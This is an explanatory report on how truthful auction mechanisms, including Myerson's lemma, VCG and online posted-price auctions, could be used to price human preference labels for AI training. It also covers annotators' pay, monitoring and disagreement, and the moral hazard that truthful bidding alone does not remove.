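# Truthful online auctions and honest preference labels for AI training

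## What does a developer buy when it pays people to compare AI answers?

A preference label is a person's statement of which of two AI-written answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build language models buy many of these labels, mostly through platforms that recruit people to give them, and train their models on them. The people who give the labels are annotators ("workers" or "labellers" in some papers), and the developer or platform that pays them is the buyer.

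Auction theory, the branch of economics that deals with trade through bids, can help a developer price this work. In a reverse auction, several sellers compete to supply one buyer. The right rules make it every seller's best plan to state their true cost, ensure that no truthful seller loses by taking part, and select sellers whose total cost is close to the lowest possible. Researchers have extended these results to auctions that repeat over many rounds. But the results don't cover the quality of the work. The developer wants careful and sincere judgements, and for most prompts it has no correct answer to check them against.

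### From a choice to a training signal

Lambert explains in his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that developers collect comparisons because judging an answer is much easier than writing one. Someone who could never write a good poem about a goldfish can still pick the better of two. Developers can build comparisons automatically when a computer can check the answer, as with a maths problem or an instruction to use only lowercase letters. They use human labels for the rest, such as tone, clarity, tact and most questions of harm. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) grant in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that checkable tasks and machine-made feedback may shrink the role of human preference data, but note that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

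Annotators follow instructions that can run to many pages. They see a prompt with two answers and mark their preference, often on a graded scale. Some scales have five points with "about the same" in the middle. The one Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models had eight points and no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one answer. According to Lambert, nearly every developer reduces the rating to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training, so "slightly better" and "much better" become the same record.

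To learn from these records, the developer usually fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(annotator chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 annotators in 100 will choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, because the formula depends only on the gap.

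Training uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. Each label changes the gap between the scores in proportion to how unexpected the label was. In the example, a label for A widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with a weight of 0.73. A careless click for the worse answer therefore narrows the gap nearly three times as much as a careful label for the better answer widens it.

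Once the reward model fits the labels, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A shorter method, direct preference optimisation, does not use a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself, replacing each answer's score with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability at the start of this training. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones. With either method, the developer pays for one bit per comparison, which records which answer the annotator chose but not how the annotator decided.

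### What only the annotator knows

The buyer sees only which answer an annotator clicked. The annotator also knows what she gives up to do the work, such as another job or a free evening, and how boring she finds it. She knows how much effort she made, including whether she read both answers to the end or skimmed the opening lines. She also knows which answer she thought was better, if she formed a view at all.

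A labeler knows her cost before any work begins and could state it in advance. She decides how much effort to make after she gets the job. That effort produces her opinion, since she has none to report until she has read the answers.

Economists describe the middle part of this with a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for an action it cannot control. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), the annotator picks a quality of work between 0 and 1. Each increase in quality takes more effort than the last, so moving from 0.95 to 0.96 is harder than any earlier step of the same size. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) has the same basic structure. In both, the company can choose only the contract, and the annotator then picks the quality that suits her best under it.

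A bid is the price an annotator asks for doing the work, and it belongs to the first of those moments. A bid is truthful if it equals her true cost, and an auction is truthful if no other bid ever leaves her better off. Labels belong to the later moments. A label is honest if the annotator puts in effort and reports what she then thinks. An annotator can bid truthfully without labelling honestly, or the reverse. If her time is worth $20 an hour to her, she can truthfully ask for $20, win the job and then click at random. Another annotator with the same cost can ask for $35 and still read every word and label honestly. Paid annotators can skip any effort that the buyer cannot see, a problem that economists call moral hazard, and truthful bidding does not by itself remove it.

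An annotator's cost also depends on how much care they take. A careless label takes seconds and a careful one takes minutes, so an annotator has no single "true cost" to state until someone sets the standard of care. Honesty doesn't guarantee that annotators will agree with each other, or that one annotator will give the same label next week.

### How annotators find work and what they earn

Platforms mostly advertise hourly rates, which vary widely. On 5 December 2026, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job-board tracker AITraining.jobs, put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour, based on 3,262 listings on 49 platforms. The listings cover all kinds of AI training work, including comparing answers. At the high end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.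 In January, Fortune (2026) found listings at Mercor, one of the largest of these platforms, that ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts.

Reported average pay depends heavily on which workers are counted. Mercor's website claimed an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had claimed $95 on a podcast that September and put the rivals Scale and Surge at about $30. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a page for job seekers, gives $31 as the average for AI trainers across the United States in early 2026. That figure covers the whole trade, while the $86 and $95 figures cover only Mercor, which recruits many professionals.

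Advertised rates also leave out unpaid hours. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by a union and an advocacy group, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. The sample is small and the groups that ran the survey have a cause to argue, but other accounts are similar. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers at the platform Outlier said that training and meetings were mostly unpaid. One in Portugal put the real hourly rate at around $4, and one in the United States at less than $5.

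Some platforms pay for a finished task. The newsletter writer gadallon, in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, cites a freelancer who received $300 for a trial task at Mercor once the company had approved it. Hourly pay can resemble piece pay, because many hourly projects set a target time for each task. More than half of the workers with such targets in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey felt that the targets were often too short for accurate work. A worker who can bill only the target time is not paid for the extra minutes that careful reading takes.

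Data companies supervise annotators largely by tracking their time. In a joint article for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza described how Mercor manages more than 30,000 workers, using an AI interviewer to screen applicants and software to monitor workers' computers. The software prompts workers who stop typing for a few minutes, and the company can deduct time classed as unproductive. Managers threatened to remove slow workers from projects, and some workers responded by turning off the timer and working unpaid. Mercor also paid bonuses of several hundred dollars, but these were for referring new recruits. The data companies forbid annotators to hand the work to an AI tool, though some annotators do it anyway. Because this kind of monitoring measures time at the keyboard, it can't distinguish an annotator who reads the second answer from one who scrolls slowly past it.

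No large buyer of preference labels is publicly known to let individual annotators bid for the work. Mercor posts a rate, which applicants accept or decline. Some related markets do use bidding. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Finding the best freelancer* (2015) describes general freelance sites such as Upwork as reverse auctions, in which an employer posts a project and calls for bids. OpenTrain, a marketplace for data labelling, lets freelancers set their own rates and choose which jobs to apply for. It tells buyers that it also invites labelling companies to submit priced proposals, which the client compares before choosing. Labellers on OpenTrain therefore compete on price, but without the fixed rule for turning bids into payments that auction theory's guarantees depend on.

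A posted rate gives annotators no reason to lie about their costs, whereas an auction has to be designed to achieve this. An annotator accepts if the rate covers her cost and otherwise declines. But the buyer learns very little. It pays the same to someone who would have worked for $16 and to someone who needed $45, and it can tell them apart only by changing the rate and seeing who leaves. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta that paid $21 an hour and offered the same workers a nearly identical one at $16. One worker told Business Insider that the group had wanted to boycott the new project but could not afford to. The workers who accepted showed that $16 was still better than their alternatives, but the buyer learned nothing about how carefully they would work at that rate.

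A developer may be able to save a good deal of money by finding out workers' costs more precisely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers the four weeks to 4 December 2026, found that the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, median advertised rates ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Part of that spread must exist because platforms want different experts, since such a broad category includes both surgeons and bookkeepers, but it is hard to believe that this explains all of it.

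### Why annotators disagree

The buyer cannot see an annotator's opinion, so it can at best measure how often two annotators give the same label. Annotators often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Coin tosses would agree half the time, so researchers often rescale the figure to run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. On that scale, the experts scored 0.428. *TaP* (2025) reports higher agreement, close to 80% on 300 samples, and compares it with a range of 60% to 75%.

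Carelessness or honest differences of opinion would produce such numbers. If every pair has one answer that any careful reader would choose, and all the disagreement comes from annotators who toss a coin, then 71.4% agreement means that about 35% of the labels are coin tosses. If nobody is careless, the same 71.4% appears when opinion on every pair divides about 83 to 17. A third label on each pair does not help to tell these cases apart, because all three experts should agree on about 57% of pairs in either case. In the study, they agreed on 57.8%.

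Rescaled agreement in the study was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts. Experts have no obvious reason to be less careful about art than about law, so much of that difference is probably taste. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists the honest sources of disagreement as ambiguous wording, different readings of the task and different values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes mistakes from cases where several answers are valid, such as when one user wants detail and another finds it wordy. A buyer that throws out minority labels can therefore lose real opinions as well as errors.

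People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers paid annotators $14 an hour to compare answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 59% of the time, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better". Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and the task was unusual. Still, these annotators matched their own earlier choices about as often as the experts in the other study matched one another, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement between people reflects lasting differences between them.

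Ghafouri and colleagues found more extreme cases in two public datasets of ratings on a scale of 0 to 100. One annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite reply, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The researchers hold that many labels reflect either no opinion or one that the annotator formed on the spot from whatever stood out. They argue that inattention cannot be the whole explanation because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

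That argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a person can pass an occasional check and lose focus between checks. Their sorting of individual cases is weaker evidence. They counted 25 of 44 inconsistent repeat ratings as missing opinions because the content, often a bare greeting, gave annotators nothing to have an opinion about, but a bored annotator would leave the same record. Whatever the cause of the inconsistency, when they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, because those annotators tended to give lower harm ratings. A buyer's choice of which annotators to keep therefore partly determines what its model will learn.

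### The time slot

Buyers rarely purchase labels all at once. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 that runs over several batches, and much of the data from the early batches is thrown out while the goals and methods settle. The theory of repeated auctions similarly divides time into time slots, each of which is one round of bidding, labelling and payment. In each slot, the buyer announces a set of comparisons, annotators submit bids, and the buyer selects the winners and applies its payment rule. The winners then label the comparisons, and the buyer pays them. Both sides enter the next slot with what they learned in the last.

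Auction theory can give strong guarantees about bids over such a sequence. No annotator gains by misstating her cost. A truthful annotator does not lose by taking part, which economists call individual rationality. The buyer's selection also comes close to minimizing the social cost, which is the total real cost of the work to everyone, with payments cancelling out.

Each guarantee has a counterpart that a buyer of preference labels would want even more. No annotator should gain by skipping the reading or by reporting the opposite of what she thinks. An annotator who reads carefully should earn enough to cover the cost of doing so. The buyer should select the annotators who supply honest labels at the lowest cost, who may not be those who charge the least per click. Annotators can state their costs before the work begins, but they exert effort and form opinions only once it has begun, and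 the buyer can observe neither. Which of the guarantees carry over from bids to labels?

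## How does an auction make a truthful bid the best bid?

Suppose a buyer wants two annotators to label one batch of comparisons each, and four people apply. A batch would cost Ana $12 in time and trouble, Ben $15, Carla $19 and Dan $24, but the buyer doesn't know these figures. Everyone submits a sealed bid. The two lowest bidders win, and the buyer pays each of them the lowest losing bid. If all four bid their true costs, Ana and Ben win and receive $19 each, so Ana makes a profit of $7 and Ben makes $4.

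Ana cannot improve on this. Any bid below $19 still puts her among the two lowest, and she still receives $19, because Carla's bid sets the price. If she bids above $19, she loses the job. Ben is in the same position. Carla could win only by bidding less than $15, which would push Ben out. Ben's $15 would then be the lowest losing bid, so Carla would receive $15 for work that costs her $19. Dan would lose $9 in the same way.

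A truthful bid is best for Ana even if the others don't bid truthfully. Whatever they bid, she must bid below the second-lowest of their three bids to win, and that bid is also the amount she receives if she wins. A truthful bid therefore wins when that amount is above her cost and loses when it is below, which is what she wants in both cases. Economists call a plan that is best whatever the others do a dominant strategy. The auction is also individually rational, since a truthful winner receives at least her cost and a loser neither works nor pays.

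Under the more obvious rule of paying each winner what they asked for, a truthful Ana would get $12 for work that costs her $12, so she asks for more and has to guess how much more. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes how buyers in ordinary auctions likewise offer less than the item is worth to them when they must pay their own bid. If Ana guesses badly and asks for $22 while Ben asks for $17 and Carla for $20, then Ben and Carla win, and the social cost is $34 instead of $27. The buyer doesn't necessarily save money either. If Ana and Ben knew Carla's cost, both would ask for just under $19, and the buyer would spend almost as much as the $38 under the truthful rule.

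The price in a truthful auction depends on how close the competition is. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) designs a reverse auction with one winner for companies that run language models. In its example, two providers spend $0.01 and $0.04 to generate each token (a word or part of one) and charge fixed prices of $0.06 and $0.07. If the two models are equally good, competition could bring the price down to $0.04, the runner-up's cost. But tests on real models showed that users could also pay more than under fixed prices. This happens when one provider has much lower costs than its nearest qualified rival, because the rival's cost sets the price.

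### Myerson's lemma

In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson worked out which auctions are truthful when each participant has a single private number, such as a cost. Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, prove the version for sellers. If losers receive nothing, an auction with winners and losers is truthful exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Selection is monotone, meaning that a winner who lowers her bid while the others keep theirs still wins.
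- Each winner receives her critical payment, which is the highest bid at which she would still have won.

To see why selection must be monotone, take one annotator and hold the other bids fixed. Let x(b) be 1 if she wins with bid b and 0 if she loses, and let p(b) be what she receives. With a true cost of c, her profit is p(b) − c·x(b). In a truthful auction, an annotator with cost c must not gain by claiming c′, and an annotator with cost c′ must not gain by claiming c:

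p(c) − c·x(c) ≥ p(c′) − c·x(c′)

p(c′) − c′·x(c′) ≥ p(c) − c′·x(c)

Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025), a set of lecture notes, combines the matching pair of inequalities for buyers. For sellers, adding the two lines makes the payments cancel and leaves

(c′ − c)(x(c) − x(c′)) ≥ 0

If the cost c′ is higher than c, x(c) must be at least as large as x(c′), so lowering a bid never turns a win into a loss.

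Monotone selection gives each annotator a critical bid, below which she wins and above which she loses. In a truthful auction, the buyer must pay her the same amount for every winning bid, since otherwise she would choose whichever winning bid paid most. Suppose her critical bid is $19 but the buyer pays her only $17 if she wins. If her cost is $18, a truthful bid would win and leave her $1 worse off, so she would do better to bid above $19 and not be selected. Now suppose the buyer pays $21. If her cost is $20, a truthful bid would not be selected, but she could bid $18 and gain $1. Only a payment of exactly $19 removes both reasons to misstate her cost. The argument about Ana shows the converse, that monotone selection with critical payments is always truthful.

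Archer and Tardos also cover auctions that give people different amounts of work. Now x(b) is the number of batches an annotator gets, and c is her cost per batch. Their payment formula is

p(b) = b·x(b) + ∫ x(u) du, with the integral running from b upwards

Suppose an annotator would get two batches if she bid below $10 per batch, one if she bid between $10 and $16, and none above that. Her cost is $8 per batch, so a truthful bid of $8 gets her two batches. The first term of her payment is 2 × $8 = $16. The integral is 2 × $2 from $8 to $10 plus 1 × $6 from $10 to $16, or $10 in total. She receives $26 for work that costs her $16, a profit of $10. The $26 is also the sum of two critical bids, $16 for the first batch and $10 for the second. If she bid $12 instead, she would get one batch and receive $16, and her profit would fall to $8.

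The integral is a truthful annotator's profit. It can't be negative, so individual rationality holds here too, but it can be infinite. If only Ana and Ben had applied for the two places, both would have won at any bid, so neither would have had a critical payment. The buyer therefore has to announce a maximum price in advance.

A maximum price can also save the buyer money. *Two-Stage Auction Mechanism for Long-Term Participation in Crowdsourcing* (Mak and Lam, 2022) describes Myerson's method for a buyer who wants to spend as little as possible and knows how costs vary among annotators. The buyer replaces each bid b with b + F(b)/f(b), where F(b) is the share of annotators with costs below b and f(b) is the density of costs at b. If costs are spread evenly between $10 and $30, this comes to 2b − $10. A buyer who values a batch at $30 should then refuse any bid above $20, even though both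 sides could have gained from hiring an annotator with a cost of $25. Because the method saves money by giving up some worthwhile trades, a buyer who cares about social cost would set the maximum at $30.

Critical payments are easy to compute if the buyer can run the selection rule quickly. To find each payment, *A Truthful FPTAS Mechanism for Emergency Demand Response in Colocation Data Centers* (2019) fixes the other bids, tries a bid halfway between the winner's own and the highest submitted, checks whether the winner still wins, and keeps halving the range. Critical payments need not be expensive for the buyer either. When *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing* (2014) replaces an earlier payment rule in its auctions with critical payments, the winners stay the same and none of them receives more.

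### When annotators differ in quality

The lowest bidder may be a poor labeller. Suppose the buyer already knows each applicant's quality score, which is 0.6 for Ana, 0.9 for Ben, 0.8 for Carla and 0.95 for Dan. (Learning these scores is a separate problem.) The buyer can then rank applicants by their bid divided by their quality, which is the price per unit of quality.

| Annotator | Bid | Quality | Bid ÷ quality | Receives |
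|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | $15 | 0.9 | $16.67 | $21.38 |
| Ana | $12 | 0.6 | $20.00 | $14.25 |
| Carla | $19 | 0.8 | $23.75 | – |
| Dan | $24 | 0.95 | $25.26 | – |

Ben and Ana win. Each would still win with any ratio below Carla's $23.75, so Ben's critical payment is 0.9 × $23.75, or $21.38, and Ana's is 0.6 × $23.75, or $14.25. If Ben asked for $22, his ratio would be $24.44 and he would lose to Carla. To win, Carla would need a ratio below Ana's $20, which means bidding below $16. She would then be paid $16, which is $3 less than the work costs her. Ben and Ana also won when quality didn't count, but Ben now receives more than Ana, whereas before they each received $19.

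*LEPA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2017) applies the same scaling to buying data from people's phones, such as traffic data. A winner receives the bid of the person she displaced, multiplied by the ratio of her contribution to that person's. For Ben this gives (0.9 ÷ 0.8) × $19, again $21.38.

Instead of dividing by quality, a buyer can subtract each bid from the value of the work and choose the producer with the largest difference, as Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026) do in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*. The buyer chooses nobody if every difference is negative. Suppose a batch is worth $40 times the annotator's quality. The differences are $12 for Ana, $21 for Ben, $13 for Carla and $14 for Dan. If the buyer chooses two annotators this way, Ben and Dan win. Each receives the bid that would have lowered their difference to Carla's $13, which is $23 for Ben and $25 for Dan.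 Rontogiannis and colleagues set a minimum quality and then choose the lowest bids. With a minimum of 0.75, Ana drops out, and Ben and Carla win and receive $24 each.

All three rules are monotone and truthful, but each selects a different pair, so Myerson's lemma can't be used to choose among them. Subtraction is the natural choice for a buyer who can put a dollar value on quality, because it picks the pair with the largest total surplus. Here that is Ben and Dan, with $35, against $33 for Ben and Ana. If quality were worth only $30 a unit, the same rule would pick Ben and Ana. Few developers could say confidently what a unit of label quality is worth to them, which may be a good practical reason to use a ratio or a minimum.

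### When the winners must cover several subjects

Buyers often need a group with the right mix of skills, not just the two best offers. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction handles such cases. The buyer chooses the group that meets the need at the lowest total bid. The buyer then pays each winner the lowest total bid that would have met the need without her, minus the other winners' bids.

In the first example, the cheapest pair without Ana is Ben and Carla, whose bids total $34. Ben, the other winner, bid $15, so Ana receives $34 − $15 = $19. By the same calculation, Ben receives ($12 + $19) − $12 = $19. VCG therefore gives the same result as the simple auction in this example.

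VCG is truthful because it ties each annotator's profit to the total for the whole group. Ana's profit is the lowest total the buyer could get without her, minus the sum of her true cost and the other winners' bids. She can't change the first figure, so she does best when the buyer selects the group that minimizes the sum. Bidding her true cost makes the buyer select that group. Her profit then can't be negative, because the buyer could always have chosen the best group without her. The same reasoning covers people with more than one private cost, such as an annotator who finds law much harder than medicine, whereas Myerson's lemma covers only one cost per person. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) describes VCG as essentially the only known general method for such cases.

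But the argument fails if the buyer selects a good group instead of the best one. Forty applicants can form about 1.1 trillion groups. Finding the cheapest group that covers a list of needs is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly. Software can usually find the exact answer for a few dozen applicants, but a platform with tens of thousands of workers may have to use a faster method that can miss the best group.

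Greedy selection is a common shortcut that repeatedly adds the person with the lowest bid per newly covered subject. Suppose the buyer needs law and medicine. Eva covers both for $22, Farid covers law for $10 and Grace covers medicine for $14. Farid is added first because his $10 per subject is lower than Eva's $11. Grace is added next because only medicine is missing and her $14 is lower than Eva's $22. The greedy group costs $24, although Eva alone would have cost $22.

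With VCG payments, Farid would lose money in this group by bidding truthfully. Without him, greedy selection would pick Eva, at $22. Grace's bid is $14, so Farid receives $22 − $14 = $8 for work that costs him $10. He would be better off asking for $12 and losing. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, gives an example with buyers in which a truthful bidder pays 11 for something worth 10 to him. The problem is hard to avoid. Nisan and Ronen prove that, for a broad class of cost-minimisation problems, VCG payments with inexact selection are truthful only if the selection is sometimes arbitrarily far from the best.

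Lehmann and colleagues keep the greedy selection and change the payments. Greedy selection is monotone here, because a lower bid can only move a person up the order, so critical payments make it truthful. Farid would have won with any bid below $11 and Grace with any bid below $22, so the buyer pays them those amounts, $33 in total. An exact VCG auction would have selected Eva and paid her $24, the cost of replacing her with Farid and Grace. In this example, greedy selection adds $2 to the social cost and $9 to the buyer's bill.

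Designers measure a shortcut by its approximation ratio, the most its selection can ever cost, as a multiple of the lowest possible cost. In the example, the selection costs 24/22, or about 1.09, times the lowest possible cost. If Farid's true cost were just under $11 and Grace's just under $22, greedy selection would still choose them, at almost $33, or 1.5 times Eva's $22. A factor of 1.5 is the limit when nobody covers more than two subjects and each subject needs only one person. In general, the limit for this kind of problem is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, where d is the largest number of subjects that anyone covers. When d is ten, the limit is about 2.9.

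Some selection problems allow much better guarantees. If the buyer only needs the cheapest group that can supply, say, 10,000 labels, monotone methods can come as close to the lowest cost as the designer likes, though getting closer takes more computing time. *A Truthful FPTAS Mechanism for Emergency Demand Response in Colocation Data Centers* uses one for a problem of this form, in which companies that rent space in a data centre offer to cut their power use.

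Other guarantees are very loose. Zhang and colleagues call their auction, in which each task needs data from several people, close to optimal. They adjust cost to favour people who have waited for work, and their limit on this adjusted cost is the optimum multiplied by twice the largest number of tasks anyone can do and by a sum like the one above. Their simulated participants can do up to ten tasks each, so the limit is at least 20 times the optimum. Actual results are probably far better than that, but the simulations compare the auction only with two other auctions, so they don't show how close it comes to the optimum.

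Some good shortcuts are not monotone. Archer and Tardos give an example with three jobs and two machines of almost equal speed, where the aim is to finish early. In an equivalent example, two annotators of almost equal speed share one job of two hours and two jobs of slightly over an hour each. A standard greedy method gives the long job to the faster annotator and both short jobs to the slower one, who ends up with more work. An annotator could therefore get more work by claiming to be slower, so no payment rule can make the method truthful. Archer and Tardos replace it with a partly random method that is monotone on average, but this weakens the guarantee from twice the best finishing time to three times.

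### What the proofs assume about the work

Every proof here assumes that the winner delivers the promised work at the promised quality, and so subtracts a fixed cost from the winner's payment. If Ana can choose her effort after winning (moral hazard), neither her cost of $12 nor her quality of 0.6 is fixed.

The assumption is reasonable in some markets. Zhang and colleagues rely on an app that collects and sends the winners' data automatically, so the winners have no chance to cheat. The assumption is more doubtful with human workers. Baek, Chen and Choi point out in *Small Profits and Quick Returns* (2019) that many crowdsourcing auctions assume everyone selected will meet the deadline. Mak and Lam relax the assumption for small jobs such as image labelling. In their auction the buyer, who must be able to tell good labels from bad ones, inspects the work and pays in proportion to how much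 of it is acceptable, so a worker with 80 good labels out of 100 receives 80% of the promised payment.

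## Do the guarantees hold when the auction repeats over many time slots?

A developer that buys labels every week has problems that don't arise in a single auction. It must decide whom to hire today without knowing who will turn up tomorrow or what they will ask, and it must make its budget last. Annotators also have more ways to lie, because they can stay away until the price improves or pretend to leave early. Designers of repeated auctions mostly assume that winners deliver the promised work, so their proofs cover only the bids.

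### Setting the price from earlier bids

In *OMG* (2013), Zhao, Li and Ma design auctions for buying sensor readings from phone users who arrive one at a time. The buyer sets a price using only earlier bids, hires a newcomer if her bid is no higher than that price, and pays her the price. As with a critical payment, her own bid can't change the price, so she has no reason to misstate her cost. Earlier researchers had proved that an online auction makes people state their true costs only if it has this form.

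To make the money last, the buyer releases it in stages. In an example from *OMG*, put in terms of labelling, the buyer has $16 for eight slots, and each annotator can do one batch. The buyer may spend up to $2 by the end of slot 1, $4 by slot 2, $8 by slot 4 and $16 by slot 8. It starts with a guessed price of $2. At the end of each stage, it sets a new price by working out how many of the earlier bidders it could have hired at a single price with that stage's budget. After slot 4 it has seen bids of $2, $4 and $5, and the stage's budget is $8. Two people would have accepted $4 each, but not all three would have accepted $2.67, so the next price is $4.

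| Slot | Annotator's cost | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $2 | Hired |
| 2 | $4 | $2 | Refused |
| 4 | $5 | $4 | Refused |
| 6 | $1 | $4 | Hired |
| 7 | $3 | $4 | Hired |

The buyer gets three batches for $10. Some older online auctions collect bids from the first arrivals without hiring any of them, and use those bids to set the price for everyone else. That gives people a good reason to arrive late. When the auction runs in stages, the buyer can hire even the first arrival.

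Annotators who can wait may still gain by hiding their arrival. Suppose the first annotator is free from slot 1 to slot 5. If she announces herself at once, she receives $2. If she hides until slot 5, her low bid is missing from the buyer's records, so the price rises to $8, which she receives. Zhao and colleagues remove this incentive with two changes. The buyer records a bid only when the bidder leaves, and it pays each winner the highest price reached during her stay. The first annotator now receives $8 if she announces herself at once. The annotator in slot 6 also receives $8, which leaves no money for the one in slot 7. The buyer gets two batches for $16, the same as if the first annotator had hidden under the old rules.

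The proof assumes each person arrives once, but annotators on a labelling platform come back. Suppose the first annotator wants one batch in slot 1 and another in slot 5. If she bids her true cost of $2 both times, she receives $2 and then $4, for a total profit of $2. If she bids $6 in slot 1, she loses that job, but that bid then helps set her price in slot 5, which rises to $8 and gives her a profit of $6.

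### The cost of not knowing the future

Designers measure an online auction by its competitive ratio. This is the best value a buyer who knew everyone's costs and arrivals in advance could have obtained, divided by the value the auction obtains. An auction with a ratio of 4 gets at least a quarter of the best possible value. Designers look for a ratio that stays constant however many people take part.

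For annotators who can't wait, Zhao and colleagues prove a ratio of 8 against a truthful auction that sees all the bids before hiring anyone. They assume that costs are drawn at random from one unknown distribution and that no single person contributes much of the value. The first half of arrivals should then hold about half of the value. The last stage uses a price learned from that half and obtains at least a quarter of that half's value, or about an eighth of the total. The ratio rises to 96 if an opponent may choose everybody's costs but people still arrive in random order. In simulations of Wi-Fi mapping in Manhattan, the ratios were much lower, at about 1.6, or 2.4 for the version that allows waiting.

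If the opponent can also choose the order in which applicants arrive, no auction has a constant ratio. For example, a buyer with $10 might find that the first applicant asks for all of it. Hiring her may mean missing ten later applicants who would have worked for $1 each, but refusing her may mean hiring nobody. Random arrival is a convenient assumption for labelling, but I don't think it is safe to base a budget on it.

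Annotators in one country tend to log on at the same hours, so low bids may come in clusters.

A proven guarantee can still be very weak. In *Online Truthful Mechanisms for Multi-sided Markets* (2016), Feldman and Gonen design an online market where advertisers buy access to users' data. Their guarantee depends on α, the largest share of the best possible trade that any one participant can account for. The market achieves at least 1 − 9.5α^(1/6) − 10e^(−2/α^(1/3)) of the greatest possible gain. If no participant can account for more than a millionth of that trade, the guarantee is 5% of the greatest possible gain.

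A developer often needs a fixed number of labels and wants to pay as little as possible for them, which requires a different measure of the auction's performance. In *Frugal Online Incentive Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Tasks Truthfully* (2014), Zhao, Ma and Liu point out that no truthful auction can keep the total payment within a fixed multiple of the true cost. If one person would do the whole job for $1 and everyone else wants $100, a truthful auction has to pay $100. They therefore compare the total payment with the lowest cost of a larger job. For example, an auction with a frugality ratio of 4 buys 1,000 labels for no more than the true cost of the cheapest 4,000.

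### Planning ahead

An auction that treats every slot separately can use its cheapest workers in the wrong slots. Suppose a buyer needs one batch in each of two slots. Kim can do only one batch, in either slot, at a cost of $4. Lena can work only in the first slot, for $5, and Max can work in both, for $20 a batch. A buyer who looks only at the first slot will choose Kim and then need Max, at a total cost of $24. Hiring Lena first and Kim second would cost $9.

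In 2010 the economists Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki extended VCG to such cases with the dynamic pivot mechanism. In each slot, the buyer follows the plan with the lowest expected cost from then on. Kim's pay for a slot is the extra amount everyone else's work would cost if she left before the slot instead of taking part and leaving straight afterwards. For the first slot, she receives nothing, because Lena and Max do all the other work for $25 either way. For the second, she receives $20, because the buyer needs Max's $20 batch only if she leaves before the slot.

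As in VCG, each person's expected profit equals the saving she brings, so she wants the buyer to have accurate costs. But the guarantee is weaker than before, because truthful bidding is best for Kim only if the others will also bid truthfully in later slots. The buyer must also know how likely each possible future is.

*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) removes that last requirement. In its setting, a seller holds a long series of auctions in a changing market, and bidders learn what an item is worth to them only after receiving it. The seller keeps one allocation rule and one set of charges for a block of auctions, then updates both and starts a longer block. At the start of each block, the seller charges nothing while the market settles. The seller also tries every possible allocation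 from time to time, partly so that a dishonest bidder cannot stop the seller from learning about some part of the market.

The seller's regret is its total shortfall against a mechanism designed with full knowledge. Apart from an error that the designer can make as small as desired, regret over T auctions grows roughly as T^(2/3). The average shortfall per auction therefore shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), and cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many auctions. Earlier work on simpler markets showed that no method can do much better.

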